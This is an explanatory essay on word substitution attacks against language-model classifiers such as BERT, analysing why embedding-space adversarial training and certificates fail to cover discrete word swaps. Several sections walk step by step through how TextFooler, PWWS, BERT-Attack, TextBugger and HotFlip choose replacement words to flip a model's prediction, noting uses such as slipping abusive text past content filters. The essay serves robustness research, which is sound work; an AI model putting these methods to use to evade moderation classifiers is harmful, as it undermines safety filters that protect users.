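# Why word substitution attacks fall outside norm-ball robustness in embedding space

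## Word vectors, norm balls and the argument in outline

A word substitution attack replaces some words in a text with near-synonyms until a language model changes its answer, although a human reader would think the meaning had stayed the same. Such an attack can get an abusive comment through a content filter or make a classifier label a hostile film review as friendly. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) sorts the defences into two groups. Adversarial training alters training examples to mislead the model and teaches it the right answer on the altered versions. Certified defences aim to prove that no alteration within a stated set can change the answer.

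Many defences in both groups alter the vectors that represent words inside the model, by up to a small fixed distance, rather than the words themselves. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) argued in *SemRoDe*, which proposed a training method of the same name, that this leaves a gap, because replacing one word with another moves the vector much further than that distance. Their argument is only a few sentences long and mixes claims about attackers, geometry and what a model learns. Separating these claims requires some definitions.

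### From words to vectors

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the research on these attacks uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. For each token the model stores a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, which it looks up before it computes anything else. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) writes the look-up as X = VZ. V is the table of all embeddings, with one column per token in the vocabulary. Z has one column for each position in the text, with a 1 in the row for the token there and 0 everywhere else. X holds the embeddings of the text's tokens in order.

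In the standard size of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers, so a text of 128 tokens becomes a list of 98,304 numbers. The layers above the embedding table can process any list of that length, but hardly any such list comes from a text, because each block of 768 has to match one of the table's 30,522 entries exactly. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, describe this in terms of the mapping from words to vectors, which gives every word a vector but leaves almost all vectors without a word. An attacker who can only type cannot reach any of the continuum of points between the embeddings of "film" and "movie".

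A vector can also move a fair distance and still be closest to its own word. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports a test in which researchers pushed embeddings in a harmful direction, by at most 0.1, and then looked up the token nearest to each shifted vector. Although the vectors had changed substantially, the nearest tokens were still the original ones.

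### Norms, balls and adversarial examples

If the original text has embedding X and the changed text has embedding X + δ, the perturbation is δ (delta), and a norm measures its size. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the L2 norm is 0.5 and the L-infinity norm is 0.4.

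The L2 and L-infinity norms of a perturbation can differ greatly in many dimensions. A perturbation that shifts each of 768 numbers by 0.01 has an L-infinity norm of 0.01 but an L2 norm of about 0.28. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses and whether that norm covers a single word or the whole text. Zhu and colleagues use the L2 norm of all the entries of X together. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, point out that one can also limit the perturbation of each word separately.

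The epsilon-ball around X is the set of all points X + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. It is round in the L2 norm and a box with equal sides in the L-infinity norm.

An adversarial example must meet two conditions, which Raina and Gales (2022) state separately in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*. The classifier's output on the changed input must differ from its output on the original, and some measure of the change must stay below a threshold ε, so that a person would not notice the change. The definition does not specify the measure. Work on images usually uses a norm, and language researchers borrowed the epsilon-ball from that work.

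The norm ball suits images well. An image reaches a model as a grid of brightness values, and a slightly different grid is still an image. Pixel values come in steps, usually 256 per colour, but the steps are fine enough that rounding matters little. If no pixel changes by more than a small ε, a viewer sees the same picture. An attacker could therefore submit any point in the ball, and every point should receive the same label. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose a norm ball because the allowed perturbations should capture what looks alike to people. They used the L-infinity ball and left fuller notions of visual similarity to later research.

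Neither property holds in embedding space. Almost no point in the ball corresponds to a text. Nearby words can also differ in meaning, because embeddings partly reflect which words appear in similar contexts, and "good" and "bad" appear in very similar ones. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in their baseline model. A ball large enough to contain a word's synonyms may therefore also contain its opposite. If it does, a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball is wrong somewhere in it.

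### Training and certifying inside a ball

Mądry and colleagues cast adversarial training as a min-max problem. With embeddings in place of pixels it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is a text drawn from the data D, X is its embedding, y is the correct answer, f is the model with parameters θ, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ in the ball that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts θ to reduce that loss. If the loss is small for every δ in the ball, no perturbation in the ball can fool the model on that input, but one outside it still might. In practice, a few gradient steps only approximate the maximum, so even inside the ball the guarantee is approximate.

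Miyato and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply this technique to text, did not offer it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They wanted a more accurate classifier, and the variant that needs no labels for the perturbed examples reduced the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Zhu and colleagues also set security aside and used their method, FreeLB, to raise BERT's score on a standard set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4. Other researchers then adopted such methods as defences. By the time of *SemRoDe*, FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB with a wider ball, had come out best in a benchmark of defences against word substitution. Formento and colleagues are therefore partly criticising a use that the technique's inventors had disclaimed.

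A robustness certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee, that the model gives the same answer for every input in a stated set. When the set is a ball, the certified radius is the largest ε for which the method succeeds. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska distinguish the full ball from the discrete ball, which contains only the points of the full ball that are real texts. If a model gives one answer throughout the full ball, it also does so throughout the discrete ball. The converse can fail because a decision boundary may pass through the space between words. The proof then fails even though every text in the ball gets the same answer. If ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest other word, the discrete ball contains only the original text, so the certificate is true but covers no substitutions.

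### What attackers know, and how researchers score them

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the parameters, and can compute gradients. Definitions of black-box and grey-box vary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to query it and read the answers. Its grey-box category covers everything between that and full knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Formento and colleagues call an attack black-box only if it uses no information from the model, and grey-box if it uses the model's labels or scores. The typical word substitution attacker, who submits a text and reads the model's confidence, is therefore black-box by NIST's definition and grey-box by Formento's.

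Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all tested inputs that it still classifies correctly after the attack has tried to change them. Both measures count inputs that the model got wrong from the start as errors. The attack success rate leaves those inputs out and is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into errors. In one of Formento and colleagues' tests, BERT without any defence classified 430 of 500 film reviews correctly (86.0%), but only 69 (13.8%) under TextFooler, a widely used substitution attack. TextFooler therefore succeeded on 361 of the 430 reviews, or 84%.

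Such figures depend on both the model and the attack, whereas a certificate does not depend on how thoroughly an attack searches. For example, the same attack left the undefended model at 75.8% accuracy with one candidate replacement per word and at 13.8% with fifty.

### The argument as five claims

Formento and colleagues start by observing that embedding-space adversarial training protects a model only up to the limit ε. They make four claims against relying on it, and a fifth follows for certificates.

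- **(a)** Most word-level attackers search over words. They have no access to embeddings or gradients, and try out replacements on the text itself.
- **(b)** Each swap adds a large perturbation whose size depends on the pair of words. Replacing "film" with "movie" adds the difference between their two embeddings, and neither attacker nor defender can ask for a smaller portion of it.
- **(c)** This perturbation often exceeds ε.
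- **(d)** The attack therefore reaches regions that the model has not seen in training, where the training offers no protection.
- **(e)** A certificate for the ball of radius ε does not apply to a substitution that leaves the ball, however sound the proof.

Dong and colleagues had made the geometric argument three years earlier, objecting that an L2 ball of fixed radius is "not inclusive enough" to represent substitutions. Formento and colleagues added the attacker's side, pointing out that word-level attacks are limited by similarity of meaning, without reference to the defender's norm. They tested their own remedy, training on texts that real attacks had produced, on BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, using two sets of film reviews and one of news articles. These models are small by present standards, and the tasks are classification with two or four possible answers. Formento and colleagues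 call such models tractable stand-ins for larger ones and leave text-generating models to future work.

Each claim can be checked separately and may hold even if another fails. The lack of access in (a) matters less than its place in the argument suggests. Formento and colleagues also ran a white-box attack that uses gradients to pick replacement words, and it leaves the ball as easily as any other attack because it still submits a word. The argument requires only that an attack go through a finite list of candidate texts one by one and make a decision on each, which is how *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes practical attacks.

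Claim (c) compares the length of a word swap with the radius of a ball, and both vary by model and method. Formento and colleagues give 0.5 as the normal radius in adversarial training and call it small compared with a word swap. (The same paper also uses ε = 0.5 for an unrelated limit, the largest angle allowed between the original and altered sentences in the output of a separate sentence encoder, which is equivalent to a similarity of at least 0.84.) For a different training method, *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports that, contrary to (c), most word-level edits stayed within the region around the clean sentences. The edits that fell outside were mostly single-character changes, which can break a word into unfamiliar tokens. With that method, attackers may well search over words, as (a) says, and still stay within the region the training covers.

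Zhu and colleagues had instead called their embedding-space adversary "strictly stronger" than one that works on text, since it can make changes to embeddings that no text can produce. They are right about those changes, but a text attacker can also make changes that the ball forbids, because it can choose any word in the vocabulary, however far that word's vector is from the original. The embedding-space adversary is therefore strictly stronger only if the ball is wide enough to contain the replacement words, and according to (c) it is not.

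In (d), the argument moves from geometry to learning, and its conclusion does not follow from the geometry alone. The model has probably seen the replacement word's embedding in other training texts, which have balls around them too, so an input outside the ball around one review is not necessarily unfamiliar. The model may also classify an unfamiliar input correctly. Formento and colleagues do, however, apply the reasoning in (d) to their own method. Because it trains only on real texts, they expect it to lack robustness to perturbed embeddings that match no text.

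For claim (e), we only need to check whether the swap lies in the certified set, because the certificate guarantees nothing outside it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked this for the whole vocabulary of BERT-tiny, a miniature version of BERT. They certified L-infinity balls with radii of 0.001 to 0.002. The two closest tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106, so no token swap fits inside balls of that size. Zhang and colleagues state that their certificates address continuous perturbations rather than word substitutions.

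## How a word substitution attack chooses its words

In their main tests, Formento and colleagues attacked models with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. All four programs find the words in a text that most influence the victim (the model under attack), collect replacements for those words, and try them until the victim's answer changes. Each trial is a query, in which the attacker submits a complete text and reads the result. The programs differ in how they rank the words and where they get the replacements.

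### TextFooler, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed TextFooler, the attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, for an attacker who knows nothing about the target model's architecture, parameters or training data but can see its prediction and its confidence in each possible label.

The attack first deletes each word in turn and records what happens to the victim's confidence in the correct label y. If the answer stays the same, the importance of word $w_i$ in text x is

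$$I_{w_i} = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus w_i})$$

where $F_y$ is the confidence in y and $x_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without that word. If the deletion changes the answer, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new answer. It sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

TextFooler then works down the list, looking up each word's 50 nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. Nearness is measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Jin and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which are ordinary word vectors adjusted with lists of synonyms and antonyms to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms further apart. Without this adjustment, the vectors would be a poor source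 of synonyms, since opposites such as "good" and "bad" can be close neighbours.

Two filters narrow the candidates. The first keeps only words with the same part of speech as the original. The second puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, encodes the old and new versions with a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and rejects the candidate if the two outputs are not similar enough. Adding this second filter changed TextFooler's replacement for "very expressive" from "very diction" to "very affective", which is at least grammatical.

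The victim then scores each remaining version. If any versions change its answer, TextFooler returns the one among them that is most similar to the original sentence and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the victim's confidence most and moves to the next word.

One of the film reviews in the paper reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which flipped the victim model's prediction. Jin and colleagues do not give the confidence at each step, so the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose the model is 95% confident that the review is negative, and that "contrived", "situations" and "totally" are the most important words with usable candidates, in that order. For "contrived", the part-of-speech filter removes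 "contrivance", and "engineered" lowers the confidence to 74%, more than any other remaining candidate. The prediction is still "negative", so the attack keeps "engineered" and tries the next word. "Circumstances" lowers the confidence to 58%. For the last word, "fully" would lower it to 46% and "utterly" to 41%. Either would flip the prediction, so TextFooler chooses the word that the sentence encoder rates as closer to the original, here "fully", even though "utterly" lowers the confidence more.

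Sometimes an attack needs to replace only one word. *TextAttack* (2020), the paper behind an open-source library of attacks, gives an example in which TextFooler reversed a BERT classifier's prediction by replacing "perfect" with "spotless".

The ranking step makes the attack much more effective. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3%. The full attack needed an average of 166 queries for these 20-word reviews and 1,134 for IMDB reviews, which average 215 words.

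### Dictionaries, masked words and misspellings

TextFooler ranks the words before it looks at replacements, so it may start with an important word that has no useful synonym. PWWS, introduced by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, avoids this by choosing each word's synonym before it ranks the words. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and finds the one for each word that lowers the victim's confidence most. It then multiplies that drop by a weight, which reflects how much the confidence changes when the original word becomes an unknown word, and makes the replacements in order of the product, largest first. On IMDB, this reduced the accuracy of a small neural network from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing 3.81% of the words. Replacing words in reading order, with the same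 rule for choosing synonyms, left accuracy at 10.00% and replaced 15.06% of the words.

PWWS can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place name with another. It picks the most frequent name of that type that does not occur in texts of the correct class. This can change the facts in a news item without changing its topic.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words, to attack another. The attack ranks the words of a text by how much hiding each one changes the victim's output. To find replacements, it leaves the word visible and takes BERT's most likely predictions for that position, because if it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well suggest "dog". Since the predictions depend on the sentence, the replacements tend to fit their surroundings better than those from a fixed list. But the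 predictions don't separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes antonyms with a dictionary.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that mixes word swaps with misspellings. The attack can insert a space into a word, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, or replace a letter with a similar-looking character, as in "fo0lish". It can also replace the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used table of ordinary word vectors. It tries all five kinds of change and keeps the most damaging. A misspelling can move the input as abruptly as a synonym does, because many models with a fixed dictionary give every unknown word the same "unknown" vector. On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded every time against commercial sentiment services from Microsoft and Amazon. Li, Ji and colleagues considered GloVe neighbours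 safe replacements, but Formento and colleagues, who used only the word swaps in their main tests, point out that GloVe clusters can contain antonyms.

### How far the candidate sets agree

For most words, the four sources of replacements overlap little. Formento and colleagues compared them with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of replacements that two sources share by the number that appear in either. They averaged it over the words that both sources contain.

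| Sources compared | Average overlap | Highest for any word |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors and WordNet | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| WordNet and BERT's predictions | 2% | 11.3% |
| WordNet and GloVe | 2.4% | 22% |
| Counter-fitted vectors and BERT's predictions | 3.6% | 38% |
| GloVe and BERT's predictions | 9% | 81.8% |
| Counter-fitted vectors and GloVe | 10.4% | 73% |

Two lists of 50 replacements with an overlap of 1.6% would share fewer than two words. The lists may overlap so little partly because their lengths differ. If WordNet offered five synonyms for a word and TextFooler's 50 candidates included all of them, the index would still be only 10%. Even so, a defender who prepares for one attacker's list covers few of the words on another's.

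The number of candidates per word also has a strong effect. Under TextFooler, undefended BERT's accuracy fell from 75.8% with one candidate per word to 44.6% with five, 33.8% with ten, 13.8% with fifty and 12.0% with a hundred. Raising the number to 150 made no further difference. Longer lists contain more distant words, but they also give the attacker more attempts. The experiment does not separate these two effects, so it is not clear support for the norm-ball argument.

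### The usual limits on an attack

Researchers long tested defences against attacks with different settings, which made the results hard to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, fixed four limits for their benchmark, and Formento and colleagues later adopted much the same ones:

- at most 50 candidates per word
- a similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and altered texts, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder
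- changes to at most 30% of the words in AG News, a set of short news items, or 10% in the much longer IMDB reviews
- at most 50 queries per word of text

For an AG News item of average length (44 words), the attack can thus change up to 13 words and make up to 2,200 queries. For an average IMDB review (208 words), the limits are 20 words and 10,400 queries.

Li, Xu and colleagues chose 50 candidates because longer lists gave the attacks little extra success. They limited the share of changed words partly because some attacks would otherwise change every word, which they thought too hard to defend against. They also limited the number of queries because almost no model withstands unlimited queries. A real attacker doesn't have to follow either limit, though a commercial service may charge for queries or cap them.

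The limits also affect which attack looks strongest. The BERT-Attack paper reported that its attack left BERT at 10.6% accuracy on AG News, compared with 12.5% for TextFooler. Under the benchmark's common limits, TextFooler was the stronger attack, with accuracy at 19.1% compared with 27.2% for BERT-Attack. The benchmark also changed some of the attacks, for example by giving TextFooler GloVe neighbours as candidates.

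None of the four limits measures distance in the victim's embedding space. Two count words, one counts queries, and the similarity limit compares whole sentences using a different model's output. TextFooler's own threshold of 0.7 does compare word vectors, but it uses counter-fitted vectors rather than the victim's. It also restricts only the angle between them, so two vectors can meet the threshold and still be far apart if one is much longer.

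Papers on these attacks mention distances between vectors, but the attacks don't use them as a limit. Ren and colleagues define an adversarial example as one whose perturbation has a norm below ε, yet no step of PWWS calculates that norm. *TextBugger* reports Euclidean distances between word vectors as one measure of how well its altered texts preserve the originals, but its attack uses sentence similarity to decide when to give up on a text. TextAttack's guide *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* sorts attacks by whether they try to make the new text look like the original or mean the same. Either kind may stay inside a defender's norm ball, depending on how long its swaps are in the victim model's embedding space, but nothing in the search keeps it there.

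### Lack of access, or the need to submit text?

According to claim (a), most word-level attackers have no access to embeddings or gradients and therefore search over words. TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack always fit this description, and the fourth attack fits it when run without gradients. But they still depend on the model's confidence, which they read after every query, so they are grey-box in Formento and colleagues' sense.

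A word substitution attack is more effective when it has information about the model it targets. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one model and gave them to two others, which amounts to attacking those models with no information about them. The other models classified between 75% and 90% of these reviews correctly, depending on the pair of models. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, they classified between 49% and 68% of the altered examples correctly.

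Does the lack of gradients explain why attackers jump from word to word? HotFlip suggests not. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, gave their attacker full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. HotFlip was mainly an attack on single characters, but it also has a version for words. Let $v_a$ be the embedding of the current word, $v_b$ that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. HotFlip in effect estimates the change in loss from the swap as

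$$\Delta L \approx (v_b - v_a)^{\top} g$$

A single gradient calculation gives HotFlip this estimate for every word in the vocabulary, whereas TextFooler has to query the victim model about each candidate. But HotFlip has to submit $v_b$ itself and cannot take just a small step along $g$. It measures its budget by the number of swaps, not by how far each one moves the embedding.

A2T, a more recent attack, also replaces whole words. According to TextAttack, it uses gradients to choose which words to replace, then takes the replacements from counter-fitted word vectors or BERT's predictions.

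Gradients do not even guarantee a stronger attack. Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with a method that used the same WordNet synonyms but estimated their effect from gradients instead of trying them out. The gradient-based method left the small network at 37.43% accuracy on IMDB, against 5.50% for PWWS. Similarly, Formento and colleagues ran a white-box attack based on HotFlip that left undefended BERT at 55.6% accuracy, far above its accuracy under TextFooler. One likely reason is that a gradient describes the loss only near the original embedding, so the estimate becomes unreliable when the replacement is far away. That would fit claim (b), that each swap adds a large perturbation, although neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

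The TextBugger paper also tests attacks that begin with a small step. They shift the embeddings along the gradient, as an attack on images would shift pixels, and then replace each shifted vector with the nearest real word. These attacks succeeded on 24% to 41% of texts. The white-box version of TextBugger, which also uses gradients but chooses among candidate replacements, succeeded on 80% to 95%, though it had the added advantage that it could misspell words.

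Attackers jump from one word's embedding to another because they have to submit real text, and they use gradients only to help choose the replacement word. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can feed it any vector and so stay inside the ball, but that is no longer a word substitution attack. Claim (a) correctly describes how most attackers search but gives the wrong reason for it.

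### Swaps that change the meaning

An altered text exposes an error only if the original label is still correct. If the attack has turned praise into criticism, the victim model should change its answer. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that attacks often fail this test. They examined TextFooler and an older attack that searches with a genetic algorithm, and asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack. An automatic checker found that 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

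Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. They required a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar check. The attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets, a drop of at least 71 percentage points on each. The limit on word similarity had the greatest effect. On IMDB, removing that limit raised the success rate from 13.9% to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% for removing the sentence limit and 15.0% for removing the grammar check.

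Formento and colleagues found the same sensitivity to sentence similarity. TextFooler reduced undefended BERT's accuracy to 14.0% when the required similarity was about 0.83, 40.4% at 0.92 and 62.2% at 0.96. The usual minimum of 0.84 is therefore near the lenient end of the range in which changing it affects accuracy.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reported even less favorable results. Its human raters tended to disagree that the replacements kept the meaning, for every attack in the study, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. It also found that taking the first 48 or 50 predictions of a masked language model, the approach behind BERT-Attack, does not work without a further limit on word similarity.

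Defenders of the attacks can reply that a text's meaning can change without changing its correct label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an example valid if people still give it the original label, and treats preserved meaning as a separate question. One of HotFlip's swaps changed "good" to "terrific" in the remark that "Enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film, which made the wording stronger but left the review just as negative. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, people's labels for the original and altered film reviews agreed 92% of the time. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people were only 2% less accurate on altered IMDB reviews than on the originals, and *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) reports similar human accuracy before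 and after an attack.

The attacks' inventors produced these figures from small samples, but the figures suggest that the substitutions usually leave the true label unchanged. Individual cases can still be doubtful. PWWS made a victim model reclassify a positive review by changing "funny as hell" to "laughable as hell", and some human readers might agree with the new classification.

Part of the objection does not apply to better attacks. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) describes one that succeeded more than 90% of the time and made at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler, though some of its replacements were not synonyms. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people told to keep the text valid also changed a classifier's answer, often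 with only a handful of queries, and produced texts of about the same quality as the algorithms did. A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), found that people's replacements were closer in meaning to the original words than those of every automated attack in the comparison except the genetic one.

The objection affects the size of the problem for the norm-ball argument more than its existence. Some attacked texts may have a new correct label, in which case low accuracy under attack overstates how often a model or its defence has failed. The geometry does not depend on whether a replacement is a good synonym. But if only very close synonyms count as valid, there are fewer swaps to defend against, and those may be shorter than the average swap in the victim's space. The limit of 0.9 doesn't show whether they are shorter, because it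 applies to counter-fitted vectors rather than the victim's.

Not all attackers need a perfect paraphrase. Morris and colleagues note that some situations call for looser limits, and someone trying to get an insult past a filter may not mind a grammatical mistake. Their strict version of TextFooler still found errors that are hard to dispute. It changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a one-sentence review, and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive.

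## How far a word swap moves the input in embedding space

Formento and colleagues claim that (b) a word swap adds a large perturbation and (c) this perturbation often exceeds ε. Whether these claims are true depends on how far apart a model's word vectors are and on what ε limits, which varies between papers.

### The length of one swap and of several

Let E(w) be the embedding of the word w, and assume for now that every word is a single token. If an attacker replaces w with w′, the perturbation at that position is

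$$\delta = E(w') - E(w)$$

and at every other position it is zero. Its length d is the distance between two entries in the embedding table, so it is the same in every sentence. BERT also adds vectors that encode a token's position and the segment it belongs to, but a swap leaves those unchanged and they cancel in the subtraction.

If the attacker replaces k words, the perturbation has k non-zero columns, with lengths d₁ to dₖ. The L2 norm of the whole text is then

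$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_k^2}$$

or d√k if all the swaps have the same length d. Each swap changes a different block of numbers, so no swap can cancel another. The total grows slowly, though: ten equal swaps move the input only about 3.2 times as far as one. Long swaps dominate it. Swaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 give a total of 1.3, hardly more than the longest one alone.

If each swap has length 1.0 and the ball has radius 0.5, both invented for illustration, a single swap already leaves the ball. Five swaps produce a combined change with norm √5, or about 2.24, more than four times the radius. Five equal swaps would fit inside only if each were at most about 0.22 long. For 13 equal swaps, the most that the benchmark by Li and colleagues allows in an average news item, the limit falls to just under 0.14.

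The number of swaps matters only when the norm covers the whole text, and even then, further swaps of the same kind do not increase the L-infinity norm. If each word has a separate limit of 0.5, five swaps of length 1.0 exceed that limit by no more than one swap does.

### When a ball contains no other text

Define the separation of a word as the distance from its embedding to that of the nearest other word:

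$$s(w) = \min_{w' \neq w} \|E(w') - E(w)\|$$

A ball around E(w) with a radius smaller than s(w) contains no other word. The same holds for a whole text. Let s be the smallest separation of any word in it. Any other text of the same length differs in at least one position, so its embedding is at least s away from the original. If the radius ε is smaller than s, the ball contains only the original text.

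A radius larger than s guarantees only that the ball contains at least one other word, which need not be a synonym or on any attacker's list. To cover an attack completely, the ball has to reach the most distant candidate at every position the attacker may change, with all of those positions changed at once. The range between these two radii is wide, and within it the ball contains some substitutions and misses others.

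The separation s(w) also determines how far a word's vector can move before another word becomes its nearest neighbour. If the vector moves by r, every other word is still at least s(w) − r away, by the triangle inequality. If r is less than half of s(w), that distance is greater than r, so the vector is still closest to its own word.

Training can change these distances. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) studies models that predict a word by comparing a context vector with every word's embedding. It calls a word ε-recognisable if, in some context, the model still scores it highest after an adversary shifts its embedding by ε. Such a word must lie more than ε from every other word, because a shift of that size could erase its scoring advantage over any closer word. Training for this property therefore tends to push words apart.

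That adversary acts at the model's output, where it predicts words, but BERT uses the same embedding table for input and output during pretraining. Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB defence updates this table, so the distance a word swap moves the input may differ between the original model and the defended one.

### What a given epsilon limits

Li and colleagues, citing FreeLB, describe 0.01 as the usual size of ε. Formento and colleagues give 0.5, which is fifty times as large. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the norm, the part of the input the norm covers, and the scale of the vectors.

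| Source | Radius | Norm | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.01 as the usual value; tests also at 0.1 and 1 | L2 | All embeddings in the text together |
| Formento and colleagues | 0.5 as the usual value | L2 in most methods | Not specified |
| *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* | 0.1 in its main training method | L2 | All embeddings in the text together |
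| Zhang and colleagues | 0.001 to 0.002 | L-infinity | Each number in each embedding |

*InfoBERT* (2020) defines adversarial texts with a separate L2 limit for each word. In a 44-word news item, a limit of 0.5 per word allows a total norm of up to 3.3. If the limit of 0.5 applied to the whole text instead, and the change were spread evenly, each word could move only 0.075.

*InfoBERT* justifies its definition by pointing out that most word-level attacks keep their replacements close in a semantic embedding space. But that space is usually not the victim model's, and two words that are close in TextFooler's counter-fitted vectors may be further apart in BERT's embedding table.

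Distances also can't be compared directly between embedding tables with different scales. Morris and colleagues show that for vectors of length 1, which counter-fitted vectors usually are, a minimum cosine similarity of c is the same as a maximum distance of √(2 − 2c). TextFooler's threshold of 0.7 thus allows a distance of 0.77, and their own stricter threshold of 0.9 allows 0.45. That 0.45 is less than a radius of 0.5 doesn't show that a strict synonym swap stays inside the ball, because the radius is measured in a different table.

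Even within one model, the scale of the embeddings is partly arbitrary. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten would leave the model's outputs unchanged. But every swap would be ten times as long, so a ball of radius 0.5 would cover only a tenth as much of the distance to the substitute word. Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings before perturbing them and Zhu and colleagues did not, so a radius that suits one method cannot be carried over directly to the other.

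A relative radius avoids the problem of scale. Zhu and colleagues used one, setting ε to 1% of the norm of the whole input, when they checked how reliably gradient steps find the worst point in a ball. If a text has n tokens whose embeddings all have length m, the norm of the input is m√n and the radius is 0.01m√n. Replacing one token with another that has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it in the model's own embedding table moves the input by about 0.45m. The text would need 2,000 tokens for even one such swap to fit in the ball.

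The stated radius ε may also exceed the distance the input can move during training. Li and colleagues note that each gradient step has a fixed length α, so t steps can move the input by at most tα, whatever the value of ε. In their tests, a radius of 1 gave exactly the same results as no limit, presumably because the perturbations never reached it.

### Measured distances between tokens

Formento and colleagues illustrate the size of a swap with a diagram. Its caption contrasts a large perturbation, fixed for each pair of words, with the usual 0.5, but gives no measured lengths. They measure distances only between groups of original and attacked texts, in the features the model computes after its last layers. A swap that moves the input a short way can still change those features a lot, so these distances cannot confirm that swaps move the input far.

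Zhang and colleagues measured the embedding table itself, though only for BERT-tiny and only in the L-infinity norm. The distance from a token to its nearest neighbour varies little around the median of 0.106. A tenth of the tokens have a neighbour within 0.072, a quarter within 0.093, and nine tenths within 0.134, so very close pairs and very isolated tokens are both rare.

These separations are measured in the L-infinity norm, but most training methods use the L2 norm. For a vector of m numbers, the L2 norm is at least the L-infinity norm and at most √m times as large. BERT-tiny has 128 numbers per token, so each L2 separation is between 1 and 11.3 times the L-infinity separation.

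No two token embeddings in BERT-tiny are closer than 0.030 in the L2 norm, so a ball of radius ε = 0.01 around a text contains no other text with the same number of tokens. Even at ε = 0.1, at least half the tokens have no other token within that distance.

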